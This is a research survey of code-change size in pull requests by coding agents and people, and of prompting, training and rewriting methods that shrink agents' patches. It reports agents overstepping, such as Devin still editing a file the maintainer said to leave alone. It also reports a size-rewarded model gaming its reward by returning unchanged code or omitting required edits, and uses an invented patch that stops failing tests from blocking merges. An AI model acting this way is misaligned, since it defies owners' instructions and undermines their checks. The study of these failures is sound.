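Many projects ask contributors to keep changes small. Google's guidelines, for example, describe 100 lines as reasonable and 1,000 as too large. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi tested one supposed benefit, faster merging, on 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects. They found no relationship between a pull request's size and its time to merge, whatever the programming language. They found the same in another 401,790 code reviews from two other platforms.

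Only merged pull requests have a time to merge, so these results don't show whether size affects whether a pull request is accepted. Kudrjavets and colleagues summarise older studies of patch acceptance. Patches of up to 15 lines in the audio software FLAC, and up to 24 lines in the file system OpenAFS, had a better than average chance of acceptance. But a study of Eclipse and Mozilla attributed only 0.3% of rejections to a patch being too large. These findings are compatible, because a longer patch gives reviewers more to object to, and they can reject it for a specific fault without mentioning its length.

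Whether a pull request is accepted seems to depend more on who submits it than on what it changes. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects, using 95 features that included the numbers of changed lines and files. A few features explained most decisions, and the most important was whether the submitter also decided on the pull request. Submitters merged their own changes in 43.6% of cases, and those merges may not reflect anyone else's opinion.

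### An experiment with mixed changes

Reviewers may find a patch harder to judge when it mixes purposes. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019) by asking 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students to review a change to a Java game of about 3,000 lines. The change combined new behaviour for one of the game's enemies with a refactoring that moved a method from all the enemy classes into their parent class. It covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects.

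Half of the participants received the new behaviour and the refactoring in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

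Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the mixed version complained that only one class used a method, when others used it too. The evidence is thin. It consists of only seven comments, and di Biase and colleagues did not adjust their p-values for multiple comparisons.

The number of missed defects is more relevant to collateral change. Participants had instructions to check that the code worked, and the change was fairly short, but the two groups together found only 37 of a possible 84 defects (44%). Splitting the change did not help them find more. Most participants had not seen the game's code before the experiment, so reviewers who know a project well would probably do better. The planted defects were mistakes in the intended change, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers notice edits that nobody requested.

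### Sizes of agents' and people's pull requests

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public collection of GitHub data. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares closed pull requests by five coding agents with those by people, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Closed pull requests | 31,268 | 6,135 |
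| Median files changed | 3 | 4 |
| Median directories changed | 1 | 2 |
| Median lines changed | 90 | 88 |
| Median commits | 1 | 2 |
| Share merged | 76.8% | 82.8% |

The agents' pull requests were slightly less spread out, and the difference in lines was not statistically significant. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found larger differences in the same collection. People's pull requests were larger on all three measures, with a Cliff's delta (the measure of overlap that Luo and colleagues used) of 0.54 for commits, 0.45 for files and 0.32 for lines. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen pull request by a person would touch more files than one by an agent about 72% of the time, and change more lines about 66% of the time.

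Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests. This probably makes agents' changes look smaller, because agents' unmerged pull requests tend to be larger than their merged ones. They also added up the changed lines in every commit. If a developer adds a line in one commit and rewrites it in the next, this method counts three changed lines, although the finished patch adds only one. People's pull requests usually contained more commits, so this would tend to inflate people's line counts more than agents'.

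Both comparisons also have a sampling problem. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* that AIDev's pull requests by agents come from repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity), while those by people come from repositories with at least 500. A difference in size could therefore come from the projects rather than from who wrote the code.

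Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, avoided that problem by sampling equal numbers of merged pull requests by agents and people from the same Python repositories in the same periods. With 2,275 in each group, the agents' changes were smaller by only 0.07 in files and 0.02 in lines, both negligible. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, but the overall figures conceal differences between agents:

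| Agent | Files, compared with people | Lines, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Devin | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Cursor | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| GitHub Copilot | −0.19 | −0.17 |

A positive number means the agent's pull requests were larger than people's. The overall result depends on which agents the sample contains. OpenAI Codex submitted 65% of the agents' pull requests in the part of AIDev that Pham and Ghaleb used, so their medians mostly describe Codex.

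### Why benchmarks show larger patches

These results seem to conflict with the survey of 28 repair systems, in which the median system changed more than twice as many lines as the developers. But a benchmark gives the agent a task that a developer has already done, while agents and people on GitHub mostly work on different tasks. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Lines the agent changes | Lines a developer changes | Tasks given to the agent | Tasks kept by developers |
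|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small task | 20 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Large task | 200 | 100 | 1 | 7 |

The agent's median pull request changes 20 lines and the developers' changes 100, even though on every task the agent changes twice as many lines as a developer would.

Developers appear to give agents a different mix of work from their own. After features and bug fixes, the agents' most common tasks in Pham and Ghaleb's data were documentation and tests, while people's were routine maintenance and build changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched their comparison by repository and period, but not by task.

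The two kinds of study also count different things. A GitHub pull request normally includes the tests its author wrote, whether that author is a human or an agent, whereas SWE-bench removes tests from the developer patch. Reviewers can also have unneeded files removed before they merge a pull request, so the merged version may be smaller than what the agent first submitted. Agents could therefore be over-editing even when their pull requests on GitHub are similar in size to those of humans. Benchmarks are better for measuring over-editing because they hold the task constant, but they don't record whether a project's owner would have objected to the extra code.

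### Larger changes and lower merge rates

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) compares merged and unmerged pull requests among the 33,596 by agents in the same part of AIDev. The unmerged ones tended to be larger, with a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for changed lines and 0.10 for changed files. Ignoring ties, a random unmerged pull request would change more lines than a random merged one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups did not differ in size.

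Pham and Ghaleb counted only 31,268 closed, unmerged pull requests in the same data, so about a quarter of the unmerged ones were probably still open. Comparing only merged and rejected pull requests could give a somewhat different result.

Ehsani and colleagues also report that each additional changed line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, which can't be right because their own coefficient corresponds to a drop of about 0.3% for every 1,000 lines. The true effect may be larger than the coefficient implies, because their model uses raw line counts and a few enormous pull requests could pull the estimate toward zero. Failed automatic checks were a much stronger predictor, with each one lowering the odds of merging by about 15%.

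Larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent in a study by Destefanis and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026). The association between size and merging therefore doesn't seem to come only from differences between agents, whose merge rates range from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. Those differences could create a misleading association if an agent with a low merge rate also wrote large changes.

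Pham and Ghaleb found no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories. Each additional commit went with about 5% lower odds of merging, so ten more commits would correspond to about 40% lower odds. But developers often add commits in response to criticism, so a high number may result from a difficult review. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) supports this interpretation, since it found no significant association between the number of commits and merging after accounting for whether anyone had reviewed the pull request and whether its author had rewritten its history during the review.

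Size also can't explain why people's pull requests have a higher merge rate, since the agents' were no larger on most measures. The different popularity thresholds don't explain it either, because Peng and colleagues found a gap when they drew both groups from the same set of repositories. They compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all intended to make software run faster. The projects merged 54.4% of the agents' and 73.3% of the people's.

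When people compared two working repairs of the same function, they nearly always found the smaller one easier to review. The weaker association on GitHub is unsurprising because reviewers there usually see only one version of a change and have many other reasons to accept or reject it.

### Reasons for rejection

Ehsani and colleagues read 562 rejected pull requests that agents had written and assigned each one a main reason for rejection. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

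| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it, or reviewers abandoned it | 228 | 40.6% |
| Another pull request did the same work | 142 | 25.3% |
| It failed the automatic build or tests | 99 | 17.6% |
| The implementation was wrong or incomplete | 34 | 6.0% |
| The feature was unwanted | 24 | 4.3% |
| Other | 35 | 6.2% |

The rejection category closest to collateral change is "unwanted feature", which includes pull requests with excessive or unnecessary changes. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". But the category also includes features that nobody wanted, where the problem is the whole pull request rather than extra edits in a useful one. Collateral change was therefore the main reason for at most a small share of these rejections. It could still have been present in many of the others, since a duplicate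 or abandoned pull request can also contain unwanted edits.

The shares vary with the sample and with how researchers define the categories. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 14 reasons for rejecting agents' bug fixes. According to the summary of that study in *VeeReview* (2026), inactivity was the most common reason, accounting for 17.3% of 306 unmerged pull requests, while failed automatic checks accounted for 6.9%. Both shares are less than half of those that Ehsani and colleagues found for similar categories.

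### What reviewers mention in their comments

Comments on a pull request can reveal objections that the decision to merge or close it does not. According to Farrag, a study by Haider and Zimmermann sorted comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The most common theme was whether the code worked correctly, followed by refactoring, documentation and style.

Farrag measured how often reviewers point to existing code outside the change. A program searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for names of files, functions and other items, then checked whether each item already existed elsewhere in the repository. It found such a reference in 6.5% of the comments, and probably missed many others. In one case, the reviewer of an agent's documentation change suggested giving more prominence to a function in a file the pull request did not touch.

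References like these reveal a kind of unnecessary code that size and locality can't identify. Suppose the agent in the invented example had written a new function to round up the page count when the project already had one. The patch would be longer than necessary, but nothing in it would show that the other function existed. A reviewer who knew the project could point to the existing function.

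The odds of such a reference were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. Farrag found a similar pattern in people's pull requests in the same repositories, with no reliable difference between agents and people. Farrag did not count complaints about unrequested edits, so the study doesn't show how common such complaints are.

### Acceptance as a label for collateral change

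Merge decisions are easy to collect, so a researcher might treat a merged pull request as free of collateral change and a rejected one as containing it. The invented example shows why that would go wrong. The agent's patch contains an edit that stops failing tests from blocking merges, but the recorded outcome depends on what else happens:

| What happens | Recorded outcome | Does the edit reach the codebase? |
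|---|---|---|
| The owner overlooks the edit and merges everything | Merged | Yes |
| The owner has the agent undo the edit, then merges the rest | Merged | No |
| The owner accepts someone else's fix first | Rejected | No |
| The owner sees the edit and closes the pull request | Rejected | No |

The patch contains the same unwanted edit in all four cases, but only in the last does the recorded outcome reflect it.

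In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests to see how often the outcome reflected the agent's work. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% had closed for reasons such as duplication, inactivity or a newer version of the same change, and the remaining 33.1% contained too little evidence to tell. Even the clear failures were mostly code that didn't work, such as changes that failed tests, rather than unwanted additions to working code.

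Merges were just as hard to interpret. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no request for revisions and no commits from a reviewer. For Codex, the figure was 165 of 167. Some of these changes may have needed no correction, but the record would look the same if nobody had read them carefully. Another 15.4% would also count as full successes for the agent if judged by merging alone, even though reviewers asked for revisions or added their own commits, often to deal with missing tests, continuous-integration settings or project conventions.

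Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer told it, "Don't edit this file at all", but Devin's next version still contained some of the changes. The maintainer asked again and merged the pull request only after Devin had reverted the file. This is direct evidence of collateral change, but a study of merged patches would miss it because the edit and the complaint appear only in the earlier versions and the comments.

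Zhang and colleagues found that some pull requests written by people are merged with no second person involved. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) warns that the same could happen with agents if one account both writes and merges a change. It also found that each additional review comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Long discussions may more often mean that the code needs corrections when an agent wrote it.

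Reviewers can also miss unwanted edits in patches of any size. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests almost immediately. These were smaller than the others and less likely to touch critical configuration files, which suggests that such files may slow reviewers down. But reviewers could still merge a short patch with a two-line edit to the continuous-integration settings because it is small. Di Biase and colleagues cite research by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli that found reviewers less effective on longer, more complex changes. Large patches may therefore contain more collateral change than their rejection rate suggests.

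What happens to code after a merge provides some further evidence. Pham and Ghaleb tracked new functions and classes and found that developers or agents later removed 7.3% of those added by agents and 4.1% of those added by people. The median removed item had lasted 3 days if an agent added it and 34 days if a person did. Quick removal could mean that nobody wanted the code, or it could be part of normal work on something unfinished. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced later bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and found that agents' merged changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often. That study counted only bugs, so it would not include a harmless renaming that the owner never wanted.

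## Asking for and training for smaller patches

Reviewers sometimes merge unwanted edits without noticing them, so it would help if agents made fewer. A team can ask for a small patch, train a model to prefer small edits, shorten the patch afterwards, or reject any patch above a size limit. All four methods make patch size a target, and a patch can meet that target and still contain edits the owner would object to.

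### One extra clause in the request

Zhu and colleagues also added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request in their injected-bug benchmark, leaving everything else unchanged. Across the 50 settings, mean excess distance (editing beyond the known minimal patch) fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess distance fell in every setting, and the share repaired rose in 40 of them.

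| Model | Excess, ordinary request | Excess, extra clause | Repaired, ordinary request | Repaired, extra clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 without reasoning | 0.140 | 0.071 | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |

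The clause reduced excess most for the models that had the most, but GPT-5.5 with the clause still had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the excess was 0.123 for the ordinary request, 0.074 with the clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a budget of three lines. The repair rate stayed between 79 and 81%. A three-line budget is harmless on this benchmark because no minimal patch affects more than two lines, but a real issue may need a larger patch.

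Similar instructions had less predictable effects in another study. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make minimal changes to faulty programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. On the Verilog programs, the instruction lowered GPT-4's repair rate from 69.5% to 56.0% but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 56.7% to 68.0%. For both models, more of the repairs were both correct and no larger than the reference fix.

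In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave the model Olmo3 7B a longer list of things to leave alone, including names, control flow and the style of error handling. The model had to make a requested change to Rust functions written by five different models. Its edits became slightly smaller on functions from three of those models and larger on functions from the other two. Without the list, Olmo3 7B completed only 12 to 24% of these tasks, so it may be poor at following detailed instructions.

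### Why a survey of repair systems found no benefit

The survey of 28 repair systems seems to contradict the result on injected bugs. Luo and colleagues sorted the systems by whether their prompts asked for small patches and compared the total changes with those in the developer patches.

| Instruction in the system's prompts | Total changes, relative to the developer patch |
|---|---|
| Explicit request for a small patch | +208.83% |
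| Implicit guidance | +49.65% |
| None | +191.39% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that how a system produces repairs matters far more than how its prompt is worded. Their comparison can't establish this, because the systems differ in much more than their prompts. Builders may have added the instruction because their system's patches were too long. If so, the systems with the instruction could have larger patches than those without it, even if the instruction shortened every patch.

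Zhu and colleagues changed only the clause, so their experiment is much better evidence than the survey that an instruction can reduce editing. But it covers functions of about ten lines, each with a tiny known repair. The survey covers whole repositories, where an agent may spend many steps searching and revising after it reads the instruction. The two results are compatible if asking for a small patch does reduce editing, but by less than the differences between systems.

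In another experiment that supports this reading, Luo and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet finished patches from four of the surveyed systems and prompted it to shorten them. OpenHands went from 127% more total changes than the developer patches to 8% more, and SWE-agent went from 691% more to 42% more. Prompting can therefore shrink repository patches a great deal, at least after they have been written. But each system lost between 29 and 44 of its resolved issues, a loss that did not appear in the injected-bug experiment.

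### Training on injected bugs

An instruction has to be repeated in every request, and training might make the preference permanent. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to retrain cheaply, on 4,141 programs with one to ten injected faults each. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the known minimal repair.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs and teaches it to reproduce the three smallest that pass the tests.
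- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of its own passing repairs and trains it to prefer the smallest to the largest.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write 16 repairs, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring repairs more likely.

The tests used 400 programs, first with the types of fault seen in training and then with 20 new types. LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, tested whether the training had damaged the model's general ability. The untrained model scored 32.6% on it.

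| Method | Repaired, familiar faults | Repaired, new faults | Excess distance, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest edits but the worst model. The model had mostly learned to undo the particular faults in its training data, so it repaired fewer than half of the programs with new faults. The excess distance doesn't reflect these failures because it is measured only on successful repairs. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many programs as DPO, with roughly half the excess distance, and did not reduce the LiveCodeBench score.

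The reward for a repair that passes the tests is

r = 0.1 − E

where E is the excess distance. A repair that fails the tests, or that the program can't parse, gets −0.2. A minimal repair therefore earns 0.1, and a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failure.

In the invented page-count function, the correct fix plus 30 tokens of input validation had an excess of 0.3675, for a reward of about −0.27. The model would have received a higher reward for leaving the bug in place. If the function had 500 tokens instead of 50, the same edits would receive a reward of about 0.04, although the owner's opinion of the validation would presumably be the same.

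The size term was necessary for small edits. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model repaired 73.5% of the programs with new faults and the excess was 0.189. Training with the size term also reduced the excess on real Java bugs from Defects4J, from 0.114 to 0.060. The model repaired only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

Zhu and colleagues got almost the same results by training an adapter, a small add-on to the model, and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. They take this as a sign that minimal editing is more a matter of style than a new skill.

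### Penalising size only when most repairs are correct

Ke and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone can make over-editing worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on programs that the model itself had inserted bugs into. As training progressed, the model repaired more programs but also rewrote more of each one.

Their alternative, PRepair, adds a penalty for size. The edit cost D is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. The model writes a group of repairs for each program, and each repair gets

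R = 1 − T × β × P if it is correct, and R = 0 if it is not

P = σ((D − mean of D) ÷ standard deviation of D)

The mean and standard deviation cover the correct repairs in the group. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so P is always in that range, and P rises with the size of the edit. T is 1 if the share of correct repairs in the group is at least α, and 0 otherwise, so large edits carry no penalty on a program that the model still often fails to repair. β sets the strength of the penalty.

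In the best Python run, α was 0.8 and β was 0.05. With these values, a correct repair gets a reward of 0.987 if it is one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.963 if it is one standard deviation larger. The difference is tiny, but the training method compares repairs within a group, so it determines which of several correct repairs the model learns to favour. Unlike the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, this one always ranks a correct repair above an incorrect one. It also needs no reference fix.

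| Model | Python, correct | Python, correct and no larger than the reference | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Rewarded with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The size penalty removed nearly all over-editing on the Verilog programs without lowering the repair rate. Those programs came from the same dataset as the training programs, so results might be weaker on unfamiliar code. When Ke and colleagues strengthened the penalty for Python by raising β from 0.05 to 0.25, the repair rate fell to 88.8% and the share of correct repairs no larger than the reference fell to 77.9%.

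### Rewriting the patch afterwards

Retraining the model behind a leading agent is expensive and often impossible for anyone but its developer. Luo and colleagues instead built RECAP, which uses a second, smaller model to rewrite a finished patch. A collector gathers the issue, the relevant code and the patch. A filter then decides whether to rewrite the patch, and if so, a refiner writes the new version.

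Unlike TRIM, which can only delete edits, the refiner can write new code. In one case, an agent had handled four connection settings with four nearly identical conditions, and the refiner replaced them with one loop that did the same thing.

The refiner is Qwen 3.5 27B, trained on 5,540 examples of long patches with shorter counterparts. These include pairs of correct solutions to programming problems, tangled commits paired with only the bug fix, and developer patches paired with versions that another language model had deliberately inflated. Some examples were already concise patches that should stay unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning trained the refiner to produce the short versions, and DPO then trained it to favor the developers' patches over longer ones it had generated.

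RECAP has three modes. Luo and colleagues tested them on SWE-bench Verified patches from Agentless, SWE-agent, Moatless and OpenHands.

| Mode | When RECAP uses the rewritten patch | Average total changes, relative to the developer patch | Change in issues resolved, by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | Never | +242.14% | none |
| Unconditional | Always | +4.24% | −4 to +24 |
| Judge-guided | When a language model considers rewriting appropriate | +9.76% | −6 to +22 |
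| Oracle-guided | When the rewritten program passes the tests | +18.55% | +23 to +42 |

All the alternatives to RECAP reduced the number of issues resolved. Luo and colleagues' abstract puts the loss at 49 to 217 issues for every alternative, including prompting, but their detailed results give 29 to 44 for prompting and 49 to 217 for the other three methods, so the full range is 29 to 217. RECAP preserved or increased the number resolved in most cases, but it lost a few issues on Moatless in two of its modes.

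The fall from +242% to +4% depends heavily on SWE-agent, whose patches started at +691%. Averaged over the other three systems, total changes fell from about +93% to −3%. Some of SWE-agent's excess was probably easy to remove, since TRIM found that temporary scripts made up half of the removable lines in patches from the same agent and model.

The number of resolved issues changed little because gains and losses partly offset each other. The four systems had resolved 1,300 issues in total. In unconditional mode, the refiner broke 93 of those fixes (7%) and turned 121 failed patches into successful ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that unnecessary edits had caused some of the original failures. But some patches may instead have succeeded because the refiner makes a second attempt at the issue, or because its model had memorised the developer's patch and could shorten and correct the agent's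 patch by recalling it.

The oracle-guided mode can't lose a resolved issue in this experiment because it uses the benchmark's own tests to choose between the two patches. Its gains of 23 to 42 issues therefore come from two attempts with access to those tests, which a team working on a new bug would not have.

Training for brevity alone reduced the number of issues resolved here too. After supervised fine-tuning but before DPO, the refiner resolved an average of 276 issues per system, compared with 293 for the same model with no training and 332 after both stages. Luo and colleagues say DPO taught the model not to cut too much, but this doesn't fit their data well, because every rejected patch in the DPO pairs was longer than the developer's and the refiner removed more lines after DPO than before it. DPO may instead have taught the model more about what a correct patch looks like.

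### Meeting a size target badly

The smallest possible patch is an empty one, and Zhong and colleagues observed a model submitting unchanged code. With CROCODIL, they trained Olmo3 7B using a reward that multiplies a score for success by a score for similarity:

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × the model's edit size ÷ the developer's edit size)

Edit size is roughly the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines. The success score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests that the edit should make pass.

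A perfect edit the same size as the developer's scores about 0.75. If the model changes nothing, the code may still build and pass all the old tests, which scores about 0.6. A perfect edit with 1.5 times as many characters and lines as the developer's scores about 0.57. The formula can therefore give a higher reward for making no edit than for making a correct but somewhat long one.

The trained model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity score, which makes the model more likely to leave code alone when it can't make the change. Unchanged code built successfully only 19 to 37% of the time, depending on which model returned it, because the rest of the developers' change often required the function to change too. Leaving the code unchanged therefore often earned much less than 0.6.

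The model also omitted required edits. In one task it had to replace one error type with another throughout a function, but it kept the old type and made an unrelated change. Training still improved the model overall, roughly halving the size of its edits and raising its success rate on functions from four of the five models. However, omitting required edits also makes a patch smaller, so these failures would have further improved the model's score on a measure of size.

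Telling agents they could leave code unchanged made them more likely to do so, both when the code needed no fix and when it was only partly fixed.

The evidence that agents write denser code is weaker. In the invented example, an agent could squeeze the ten lines of input validation into one long line, which would shorten the patch from 42 lines to 33 without changing what it does. Zhu and colleagues count tokens, so this would barely affect their measure. But in seven of their 50 settings, the preservation clause reduced excess distance while increasing the complexity added by the repairs, measured by branches and nesting. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, added complexity rose from 1.56 to 1.72. On average, though, the clause reduced added complexity by 26.6%. The increases may also partly reflect which repairs passed the tests under each request.

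RECAP's training probably makes its refiner omit tests, although Luo and colleagues did not count how often this happened. The refiner learned to imitate SWE-bench's developer patches, which contain no tests. In unconditional mode, its versions of SWE-agent's patches edited 2% fewer files on average than the developer patches, so they probably included few test files. Omitting tests would not lower the benchmark score. Zhu and colleagues could not have observed this failure because their models returned only a single function.

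None of these studies checked for shallow fixes in the wrong place, so such fixes remain only a possibility. In the invented example, an agent could leave the page-count function alone and add 1 to its result in src/views.py. This patch changes two lines, the same as the correct fix, so a size limit can't separate the two. It gives the right answer for 41 items, but for 40 items it gives three pages instead of two, and any other code that calls the function still gets the wrong count.

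### Fixed and relative limits

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on the number of changed lines. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea in training, subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with patch size up to a maximum, regardless of how large a change the task requires. The cap stops size from overwhelming the rest of the reward, but once a patch reaches it, further growth adds no penalty. If the penalty reached its maximum at 40 lines, the invented 42-line patch would receive the same penalty as the real 16,881-line change made to remove three lines of dead code.

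A relative limit allows more lines for a larger task. The table applies three limits to the invented 42-line patch, to a shorter version of it with only the fix, the test and the continuous-integration edit, and to the earlier ten-file patch that adds a required argument. The developer's patch has 10 lines for the page-count task and is assumed to have 40 for the ten-file task, the same as the agent's.

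| Limit | Full page-count patch (42 lines) | Shorter page-count patch (12 lines) | Ten-file patch (40 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 50 lines | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Twice the developer patch | Reject | Accept | Accept |

Only the relative limit rejects the bloated patch and accepts the necessary ten-file change. But all three limits accept the shorter patch, even though it still stops failing tests from blocking merges. Excluding tests from the line count would not solve this, because the developer's fix would then have two lines and the limit would be four, exactly enough for the fix and the continuous-integration edit.

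A relative limit also needs an estimate of the task's size. CROCODIL takes it from the developer's edit, which exists for past changes but not for new issues. PRepair compares a model's correct repairs with each other, so it needs no developer patch, but it rewards the shortest repair even if all of them are too long. A team could similarly have an agent attempt the same issue several times and compare the patches that pass the tests. The team would still have to read the shortest patch, since every attempt could contain the same unwanted edit.
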